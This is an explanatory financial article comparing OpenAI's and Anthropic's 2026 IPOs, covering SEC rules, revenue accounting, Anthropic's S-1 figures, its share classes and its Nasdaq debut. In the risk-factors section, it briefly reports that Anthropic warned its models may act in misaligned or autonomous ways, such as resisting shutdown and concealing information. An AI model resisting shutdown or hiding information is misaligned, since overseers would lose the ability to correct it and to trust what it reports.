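OpenAI might list under different rules from Anthropic's. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to reserve its strictest category for companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares, and to give newly listed companies a five-year "on-ramp". About 81% of listed companies would qualify for lighter disclosure, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, hopes to persuade more companies to list. Dunshee (2026) pointed out that start-up owners now mostly cash out by selling to another company.

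OpenAI is worth several hundred times the $2 billion threshold, but it may still benefit from the on-ramp. Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements* describes this as a longer period after an IPO before the fullest duties apply. If it covers new public companies of every size, OpenAI could benefit until about 2032. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) predicts savings for "newly public companies" as well as for existing ones below the threshold, which could mean that the on-ramp has no size limit.

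Companies in the lighter regime could leave risk factors out of their periodic reports, disclose less about executive pay and go without an outside auditor's opinion on their internal controls. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that he supported simpler categories but opposed this version because Congress had meant the lighter rules to help young companies temporarily. Under the current rules, a newly listed company of OpenAI's size needs the auditor's opinion from its second annual report. Friar reportedly thought in the spring that OpenAI's controls were not good enough. The exemption would therefore be valuable to OpenAI, but investors would lose an independent check on those controls.

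The SEC had not finalized any of these changes by the end of October. If it adopts them before the new year, they could affect offerings and reports as early as 2027, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*. Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the changes include limited amendments to the rules on how old a company's accounts can be, so some of the dates in the table could move. The SEC has also been asking since January how it should reform Regulation S-K, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*.

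### Gross and net revenue

Even when audited, two companies' revenue figures are not comparable if the companies count sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider. The provider keeps $25 and passes $75 to the model's developer, which spends $45 on computing and other costs. The developer can record the sale in one of two ways, depending on its contract with the provider.

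| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Cloud provider's share, as an expense | $25 | none |
| Computing and other costs | $45 | $45 |
| Operating profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 40% |

The profit is $30 either way, because the developer doesn't keep the provider's $25. Recording it as revenue and then as an expense only adds $25 to each total.

Whether a company counts the full price of a sale or only its commission depends on who controls the product or service before the customer gets it. A shop that buys shirts and resells them is a "principal" and counts the full price. A website that arranges hotel bookings is usually an "agent" and counts its commission. To judge who has control, accountants look at who must put things right if the service fails, who sets the price, and who bears the loss if nobody buys. Francine McKenna, an accounting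 professor, told Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the answer depends on who controls the client relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

Anthropic considers itself the principal when it sells through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it records the full price as revenue and the provider's share as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and counts only its own share. Both treatments can be correct because the contracts differ. But OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to a later account of a Reuters report from June. Anthropic replied that it was following the accounting standards.

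SEC staff do question these judgments. When Groupon first filed for its IPO in 2011, it counted as revenue everything customers paid for its vouchers, including the share it passed on to restaurants and shops. After SEC staff challenged this, it switched to counting only its own share, which reduced its 2010 revenue from $713 million to $313 million but left its losses unchanged.

Gross and net revenue can also grow at different rates. If a developer sold $100 directly last year, and this year sells the same amount directly plus another $100 through the cloud provider, its gross revenue doubles but its net revenue rises by only 75%. The two rates are equal only if the share of sales going through partners stays constant, and at Anthropic that share had been rising quickly.

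The choice also affects valuations based on a multiple of sales. At 15 times revenue, a developer with $70 billion in revenue is worth just over $1 trillion, and one with $50 billion is worth $750 billion. Investors had both of these revenue figures for OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

In September, Axios and others reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported a lower figure, and a source told Reuters that OpenAI had now given investors a September run rate of almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Mills said investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue in the earlier figure by adding the full value of sales through partners.

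*AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that AI companies' shares fell on the news. OpenAI's business was the same as the day before, but investors had good reason to change their minds. The net run rate was about $40 billion in mid-August. Anyone who compared this with $70 billion would have thought OpenAI had grown by 75% in a few weeks, when it had grown by about 25%.

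The $70 billion was also a poor match for Anthropic's figure. Reuters calculated that cloud partners keep about 16% of what Anthropic sells through them, and those sales made up about half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If Anthropic had counted only its own share, its revenue would have been about 8% lower, whereas grossing up raised OpenAI's by about 40%.

The gap probably comes from OpenAI's revenue split with Microsoft. Earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion, it received 20% of what customers paid for its models on Azure, The Decoder reported. If those terms still applied in September and Azure explained the whole gap, customers were spending about $25 billion a year there, of which OpenAI counted $5 billion and Microsoft kept $20 billion. OpenAI would have kept 20 cents of each dollar, compared with the 84 cents Anthropic keeps when it sells through a partner.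 Adding the other 80 cents to OpenAI's revenue makes the two companies' methods match, but it counts a lot of money that OpenAI never receives. Taking 8% off Anthropic's July run rate of $65 billion, which gives about $60 billion, would have been simpler.

OpenAI's own figure is partly gross too. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reported the total before that deduction. An S-1 would have to explain both arrangements in its accounting policies. If OpenAI switched from gross to net between periods, it would have to disclose the change and restate the earlier period.

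### What a company may leave out

A company can leave some of what investors would most like to know out of its S-1. It may redact parts of the contracts it files if they are not material to investors and it normally keeps such terms private. Since 2019 it has been able to do this without asking the SEC first, though SEC staff can demand the full text. Amazon redacted the milestones in its OpenAI contract this way. OpenAI would probably redact the hourly price it pays to use a chip, which its competitors would want to know.

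No rule requires an AI developer to publish what a particular model cost to train or whether the model earned that money back. Sacra pointed out that Anthropic reports a single expense for compute and infrastructure that covers more than answering customers' requests, so dividing revenue by that expense does not give a gross margin. Accounting rules do require a company to publish the main categories of expense that it regularly reports to its top decision-maker. If Altman regularly receives separate totals for training models and for running them, OpenAI might have to publish both totals.

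Forecasts are optional, and companies going public almost always leave them out. A 1995 law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but Congress excluded IPOs from that protection. Large investors usually get forecasts by talking to analysts at the underwriting banks, who meet the company's managers and make their own projections. Small investors rarely see those numbers before they buy. OpenAI reportedly plans to spend more than $200 billion before it generates cash. It would not have to publish that forecast, but it would have to disclose any contracts it had signed to carry out the plan.

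Regulation S-K also does not mention the results of internal safety tests. If a test showed that OpenAI could not sell a model it was counting on, the result would probably be material and OpenAI would have to disclose it. Most results are less clear-cut, and the company's managers and lawyers make the first judgment about what investors need to know. They have less freedom once the prospectus describes the company's safety work. If a developer wrote that it tests every model thoroughly before release but left out that it had cut the tests short to meet a launch date, it would be misleading its readers even if each sentence were literally true.

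### Liability for false statements

The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and telling buyers otherwise is a crime. The law relies largely on the threat of lawsuits to keep prospectuses accurate.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood when it took effect, or left out something important that it had to include. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them, and most need not have read the document. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed, the underwriters and, for the audited accounts, the auditors. The company has very few defences if the statement was false. The others can avoid liability by showing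 that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statement was true. Friar would have to sign as finance chief, so she could be personally liable for the accounts.

Suppose OpenAI sold $60 billion of shares at $100 each, and the price fell to $60 after a false statement came to light. Buyers who still held their shares could claim up to $40 a share, or $24 billion in total if everyone sued. OpenAI could reduce this by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general drop in technology shares. Anyone who wilfully puts a falsehood in a registration statement can also go to prison for up to five years.

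Private investors have less protection. If OpenAI misled them in a briefing, they would generally have to prove that it did so knowingly or recklessly and that they relied on what it said. Someone who bought shares in a listed chipmaker because of the $70 billion story would be even less likely to recover money from OpenAI.

Buyers can sue under section 11 only over shares that the company sold or registered through the faulty document, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case about the software company Slack. Right after an IPO, buyers can easily prove that they hold such shares, because the lock-up keeps nearly all others off the market. Once employees and early investors start selling their older shares, someone who buys on the exchange can rarely show which kind they bought. If OpenAI let its staff sell some shares within weeks of listing, later buyers could lose the right to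 sue under section 11 sooner.

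## What Anthropic's filing showed, and what OpenAI's would have to answer

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, nearly five months after submitting its confidential draft. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, counted 22 underwriters and 34 exhibits, but the filing omitted the share price, the number of shares and the total the company had promised to spend on computing power, which appeared as "more than $" and then a blank. A week later the company filed an amendment with the spending total and unaudited accounts to the end of September.

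### One profitable quarter

Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023. Its revenue rose more than ninefold to $386 million in 2024 and reached $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It took in more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The table uses figures from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter costs and the second-quarter compute bill are calculated from those figures by subtraction and division.

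| 2026, $ billion | January to March | April to June | July to September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 3.4 | about 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | about $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 | $1.77 |
| Operating result | –1.7 | +1.0 | –0.6 | –1.3 |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while its operating costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company estimated that price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters.

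In the amendment, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic gave two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss. One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' gifts to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

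That $5.0 billion was just over half the quarter's compute bill. If the same capacity had cost a fifth less, the $1 billion saved would have erased the loss. OpenAI had the same trouble in 2025. Anthropic's third quarter somewhat supports OpenAI's complaint that Anthropic had failed to foresee demand. Buying too little computing power was expensive for Anthropic too, though far from ruinous.

Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely before the amendment came out, called Anthropic profitable. By the official measure, it was profitable in one quarter out of three. Its adjusted margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donations, was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second.

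Anthropic's cash is the better argument for his view. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion over the nine months, after using up about $2 billion in the same period of 2025. Some of that improvement may reverse, because the company attributed the first half's gain partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Operating cash flow also excludes spending on equipment. Even so, Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. OpenAI's operating losses were $21.6 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $0.7 billion for Anthropic.

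Anthropic's cost of serving customers is harder to determine. Kahn put it at $2.4 billion for the first half, with another $9.7 billion for computing used in research. Together these come to $12.1 billion, but Anthropic's whole compute and infrastructure bill for the period was $8.95 billion. Adding the $3.15 billion of personnel costs that Franzen lists brings that bill to exactly $12.1 billion, so Kahn's research figure probably includes researchers' pay. If the $2.4 billion is right, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving customers, before paying its cloud partners. That would be a remarkable margin for a company that had to ration use in April, and it deserves some suspicion until Anthropic has published results for a few more quarters.

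### How a $1.3 billion loss became $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, about 80 times its operating loss. Most of the difference is a fair-value charge, an accounting loss a company records when securities it has issued rise in value.

A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares at a fixed price. If an investor lends a company $1 billion this way and the shares triple in value, the investor can exchange the note for $3 billion of stock. The company now owes $2 billion more than it borrowed, so it records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nobody anything. Anthropic had issued notes like this, and its recorded loss grew as investors raised its valuation from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May.

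| 2026, $ billion | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| Fair-value charges | 72.39 | 21.94 | 94.32 |
| Everything else | 7.67 | 0.79 | 8.46 |
| Net loss | 80.75 | 23.29 | 104.04 |

Most summaries leave out the $8.5 billion in the third row. Franzen found $8.72 billion of other non-cash charges on financial instruments in the first-half cash-flow statement, about $1.05 billion more than is needed to explain the first-half part of that row. Something must have offset the excess, most likely interest on the company's very large cash balance. The $0.8 billion for the third quarter could be any mixture of similar charges, interest and tax.

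When the notes convert, existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. But the charges stop at that point, and Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already. Anyone estimating how long Anthropic's money will last can ignore the $94 billion.

### Customers for a month, suppliers until 2045

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, and about 250 of them spent at least $10 million. These customers supplied 74% of revenue, according to Sacra, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

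Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue over the nine months but only 21% in the third quarter. That implies about 29% in the first half, so Anthropic has been getting less dependent on them. The company also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion in nine months, came from customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms. It would lose that revenue if it enforced its rules perfectly.

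The S-1 also helps resolve the old argument about how Anthropic counts partner sales. Anthropic reports gross revenue, so the cloud platforms' share appears among its expenses. Franzen gives $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half. Even if all of that had gone to the cloud platforms, Anthropic would have kept $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue, more than OpenAI's $12.4 billion in revenue for the same six months. OpenAI could fairly say that Anthropic's method raised its reported sales, but the method does not account for Anthropic's lead.

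The most alarming figure in the filing is the roughly $895.4 billion in purchase contracts and leases, nearly all for computing, that Anthropic signed by the end of September and in the weeks after. Its customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future revenue, or about $1 for every $65 Anthropic had committed to spend. About 79% of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. One equipment lease alone will cost $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic warned that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements.

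The total is less daunting because the commitments are spread over many years. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from 30 September. It expects to incur $447.5 billion in all before 2031, which leaves about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, at an average of some $30 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $68 billion, which would roughly cover the first year's commitments but leave nothing for other expenses. Sales would have to grow by more than two-thirds just to cover the annual commitments from then until the end of 2030.

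Earlier in 2026 Amodei warned that overestimating revenue by a fifth could bankrupt Anthropic. He has since signed commitments nearly as large as the $1.15 trillion that Rolfes attributed to OpenAI. The third quarter is presumably part of the reason, because Anthropic intends the new capacity to replace its expensive short-term rentals. Kahn reported that Anthropic is also pushing business customers towards multi-year deals with minimum payments in exchange for lower prices.

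### Five kinds of share

Before the filing, the data firm PitchBook (2026) listed founder control and the future of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust among the unknowns the S-1 would resolve. The S-1's cover page settles both and describes five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeats with only small changes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
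|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees, except the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

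The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. According to Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust, directors they appointed became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined in April 2026. The founders' single share lets them decide the election of the other directors and almost everything else that goes to a general vote.

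So if every other shareholder votes against the founders, the founders still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. An investor who owns 1% of the Class A stock has about half a percent of the vote. Public shareholders have a claim on future profits but very little say in how the company earns them. Those with $2 million of stock can also sue directors over how they balance profit against the company's public benefit. Because the Trust can pick most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which may opt out of some rules on independent directors.

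The Trust's position is weaker than the table suggests. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can overrule it by acting together, and that it will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks like a competent governance body rather than one focused on AI safety. A trustee who wanted to stop a dangerous release could replace directors, but the founders and employees might be able to undo the decision. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 showed how much staff support can matter in a fight over who runs an AI company, and Anthropic has written some of that power into its share classes.

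### What Anthropic told investors to fear

Anthropic's filing summarises 18 risks, including that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". According to Sacra, the behaviours the company describes include resisting shutdown and concealing information. The company also warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Franzen noted that some contracts with outside evaluators leave Anthropic with unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties. The company also says it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the business that uses it.

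The amendment added a more specific warning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on which abilities require which safeguards, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company wrote that, based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, it might "imminently" cross that threshold. Doing so would trigger further safety requirements, which could delay products. This is a better risk factor than a general remark about misalignment because readers can later check whether it came true.

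Mowshowitz still thought the S-1 played down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, while presenting AI that helps build better AI as the core of the business plan. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to build such AI, and that it would not slow down alone. The brief mention of existential risk is a little surprising, given that Anthropic's chief executive had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. One explanation may be that lawyers write more about risks that could lead to lawsuits.

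Anthropic disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had sent it an investigative demand in October for information on privacy, data protection and product safety, among other things. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) considered the company's relations with the government worrying enough to mention Trump in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

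Much of that worry comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California held that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The majority accepted that a developer's ability to influence its own models can be a security risk. OpenAI has the same ability, so its lawyers will have to consider whether its filing needs a similar warning.

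### Which leaks held up

Reuters obtained a draft of the prospectus in late September, and Bloomberg reported preliminary third-quarter figures shortly before the amendment. Readers can now compare the draft and the figures with what Anthropic published.

| | Reported beforehand | In the S-1 or its amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss, 2025 | $42 billion | $41.97 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | more than $11.5 billion | $11.56 billion |
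| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 11% | 15% |
| Compute commitments | $518 billion | $895.4 billion |
| Customers above 10% of revenue | two | none in the first nine months of 2026 |

The historical results were almost exactly accurate. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) had also reported from the Reuters leak that $34 billion of the 2025 loss was an accounting charge. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) gave the remainder, about $8 billion, as the operating loss.

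The third-quarter margin was wrong by more than rounding can explain. An 11% margin on revenue of $16.8 billion is about $1.8 billion, while a 15% margin on $16.96 billion is about $2.5 billion. A difference of $700 million within a few weeks is not shocking. Revenue is nearly final when a quarter ends, but the accountants may still be deciding which costs belong to that quarter and which of those to leave out of the "adjusted" figure.

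The compute figures went out of date fastest. In June the investment firm InterCapital could find about $145 billion of commitments across three known arrangements. The September draft listed $518 billion. In October Kahn estimated up to $750 billion from the S-1 and Mowshowitz about $800 billion. The amendment then gave $895.4 billion. Some of this growth came from wider definitions, such as counting leases that had not yet begun, and some came from new deals. The commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

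The two large customers in the draft may also have been real. A customer that accounted for more than 10% of revenue in 2025 could easily have fallen below that level in 2026, when total revenue grew so much. The draft and the amendment would then both be accurate, but for different periods.

Judging by this record, leaked figures for OpenAI's past revenue are probably fairly reliable, and the $6.7 billion reported for its second quarter is probably close to what its accounts will show. Its reported margins are probably less reliable, and any total for its compute contracts may be off by hundreds of billions of dollars by the time it files.

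### What OpenAI's S-1 would have to settle

In June, Axios expected OpenAI's S-1 to be public by the time Anthropic set its price, which would let investors compare the two companies (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). But OpenAI's draft was still confidential when Anthropic listed, so investors had to value Anthropic without it.

The first gap is partner accounting. OpenAI's September run rate was almost $50 billion or about $70 billion, depending on the accounting method. Outsiders could estimate the maximum Anthropic paid its partners because the company records those payments as an expense. OpenAI reports net revenue and has no such expense, so readers will depend on the notes to its financial statements to learn how much its customers spend through Microsoft. They will also need to know how OpenAI accounts for sales through Amazon, where its contract may be different and the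 accounting may differ too.

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. At 20%, the payment would have been about $1.3 billion for the second quarter, and it would be $10 billion a year on a run rate of $50 billion. Investors need to know when the payments end and whether they are capped, because ending them would improve OpenAI's results more than most new products could. The filing's ownership table would show whether Microsoft's stake has fallen to about 23%, as the terms of the March round implied.

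Microsoft is one of several suppliers that own part of OpenAI. Amazon invested $50 billion, and its cloud contracts with OpenAI are due to bring it $2.76 in sales for every dollar of that investment. That is not necessarily a bad deal for OpenAI, which needs the computers anyway. But outsiders can't see whether OpenAI pays a market price for them, or whether an expensive cloud contract helped to justify a high share price. Anthropic has similar ties. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that Amazon had bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes and had offered it a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic gives most of its strategic partners nonvoting shares, though. OpenAI's S-1 would show whether its supplier-investors have any rights that ordinary buyers won't get.

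OpenAI's compute commitments matter more to its survival than any of this, and public estimates of them differ widely. Rolfes's total is about twice the planned spending by 2030 that Fortune reported. Both may be right, because contracts can run well beyond 2030, as half of Anthropic's do. A yearly schedule would be far more useful than either total. If the Oracle contract does cost $60 billion a year from 2027, it alone would exceed OpenAI's September run rate. Anthropic's first-year commitments to all its suppliers are about equal to its annualised revenue. On these figures OpenAI is in a tighter position, but only if its contracts are as rigid as Rolfes believes, which Munster disputes.

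Anthropic's S-1 is little help in judging the cost of OpenAI's free users, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August, according to Sacra, and most of them pay nothing. In the first quarter OpenAI had $2.2 billion left from revenue of $5.7 billion after direct costs, a gross margin of 39%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of those costs came from free users. If it was $1 billion, the margin on paying customers was about 56%, and OpenAI could become profitable by converting more free users or showing them advertisements. If it was almost nothing, the paying business itself has a low margin. The reported margin will also depend on whether OpenAI classifies the cost of free use as marketing, which would raise the margin without reducing total costs.

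The OpenAI Foundation's control is better documented than OpenAI's finances. The Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's whole board, whereas Anthropic's Trust appoints a majority. It also owns about a quarter of the company, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it loses money when the shares fall. Axios considered Anthropic's duty to balance profit against a public benefit more important than OpenAI's foundation, and thought some investors might value Anthropic's shares lower because of it. But OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation and has the same legal duty on top of the Foundation's control, so it is hard to see why investors would discount only Anthropic.

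When it lists, OpenAI could create new share classes, as Anthropic did, and one could give Altman votes he does not have now. Its S-1 would have to explain the Foundation's right to further shares. If accounting rules require OpenAI to treat that right as a liability, a rising share price could produce large paper losses like Anthropic's.

Lawsuits are the item most likely to change before OpenAI files. The company faces The New York Times' copyright case, similar claims by other publishers and authors, and a possible appeal by Musk. The FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry, begun in the summer, into possible breaches of consumer protection law. A copyright judgment could be expensive but would probably be a single payment. An FTC order could restrict how OpenAI designs or sells ChatGPT for years, and its financial effect would be harder to estimate before the shares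 go on sale.

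## Anthropic lists first, November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Friar's guess of September was about two months early, but she was right that Anthropic might go first. She had told staff that it would be fine if Anthropic did.

When it launched its roadshow on 10 November, Anthropic (2026) planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept those terms a week later. On the evening of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) increased the number of shares to 980 million and set the price at $83. The original plan would have brought in about $61 billion at the middle of its price range. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, a third more, and broke the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June.

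The press also reported larger totals, which include more shares. By 20 November the banks had used their full option to buy 15% more shares at the same price, which raised the public offering to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of nonvoting shares privately at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) reported a combined total of $119.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold in the offering, so Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees, nearly as much as OpenAI's investors had committed in March.

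Investors paid this despite the public alarm about AI that had made Altman call September "an ill-advised moment to go public". Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the day it set its price. Protesters stood outside the next morning. The mood may have been worse in September, but Anthropic still sold shares above its planned range two months later.

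### What $1.5 trillion counts

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes that this value is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares not yet issued that staff and lenders can obtain through stock options, share grants and convertible notes. Dividing $1.5 trillion by $83 gives about 18 billion shares.

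Only 13.4 billion shares were outstanding after the offering, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and at $83 each they were worth $1.1 trillion. The public bought 8.4% of the outstanding shares, or about 6% of the fully diluted total. Without the banks' extra shares, the public would have bought 7.3% of the outstanding shares.

The two measures are easy to confuse. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) put Anthropic's market value at $1.58 trillion on 3 December, when the shares closed at $121.04. That looks only 5% higher than $1.5 trillion, although the share price had risen by 46%. On a fully diluted basis, the company was worth about $2.2 trillion.

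### The first two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. They were close to $97 about half an hour after the first trade and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The low of the following week comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The last column shows how much more or less Anthropic would have raised by selling its 1.103 billion shares at each price.

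| | Share price | Compared with $83 | Difference for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | +$31.4 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | +$15.6 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% | +$5.8 billion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | –11% | –$10.1 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | +$25.9 billion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% | +$42.0 billion |

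Anthropic could not have sold all its shares at the opening price of $111.50, which would have raised an extra $27.3 billion on the 956 million shares it sold before the banks used their option. An opening price only balances the orders waiting at that moment, and investors traded 857 million shares on the whole first day. The closing price is a fairer guide to what Anthropic gave up, though judging by the price a week later, it seemed to have given up nothing.

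The banks' option may have made the fall worse. In most IPOs the banks sell the extra shares at the start and buy them afterwards, from the company if the price has risen or on the exchange if it has fallen. Buying on the exchange supports the price. Anthropic's banks had taken all the extra shares from the company by 20 November. That brought Anthropic another $12.2 billion, but it probably left the banks with little reason to buy when the price dropped below $83 a few days later.

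On 4 December, Anthropic's shares reached a new high of $124.17 and then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. New York time, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

### Did Anthropic use up the money?

Fund managers can put only so much into AI shares, and they may have already spent it by the time the second company lists. Anthropic's offering is evidence against this, because it raised more than planned five months after SpaceX had taken $75 billion from public investors. The comparison is imperfect because many of SpaceX's buyers wanted to invest in rockets and satellites, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same thing.

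Other technology shares fell around the listing, as they should have if buyers had been selling them to pay for Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) reported that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell for a fifth day in a row on 19 November, with Nvidia and AMD leading the chipmakers down. But investors also put the chance of a December rise in interest rates at 94%, which was reason enough to sell.

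Anthropic's shares then rose nearly 50% in six trading days, which suggests that investors had not run out of money. But most of the company's shares were locked up, and when few shares are available, even modest buying can raise the price a lot.

Better evidence will come in mid-February, when large US fund managers must report the shares they held at the end of December. Comparing those reports with the previous quarter's will show which managers bought Anthropic and roughly what they sold. The reports do not cover small investors, for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Those who missed out on these shares and bought at the opening price were down by a third at the low, within about a week. That may make some of them more careful about OpenAI.

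By Mowshowitz's calculation, Anthropic already had $131 billion before the listing, and the proceeds would bring that to nearly $250 billion. That would cover its compute commitments until about the spring of 2029 even if its customers paid it nothing, though not its other costs as well. OpenAI had counted on the March round for flexibility, but at its recent rate of losses that money would last until some time in 2027. This gap is the best reason to doubt Friar's reassurance, because Anthropic can now outbid OpenAI for scarce computing power, and OpenAI cannot match its bids without raising another large sum.

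### Index funds and locked-up shares

An index fund has to hold the companies in its index, whatever their price. Newly listed companies used to wait months to join the main indexes, but some index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX's IPO. A company can now join the Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on that exchange, after 15 trading days. Anthropic will join on 21 December. It qualified for the fast route, but the date was so close to the annual review that Nasdaq added it as part of the review instead, as 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026) explained.

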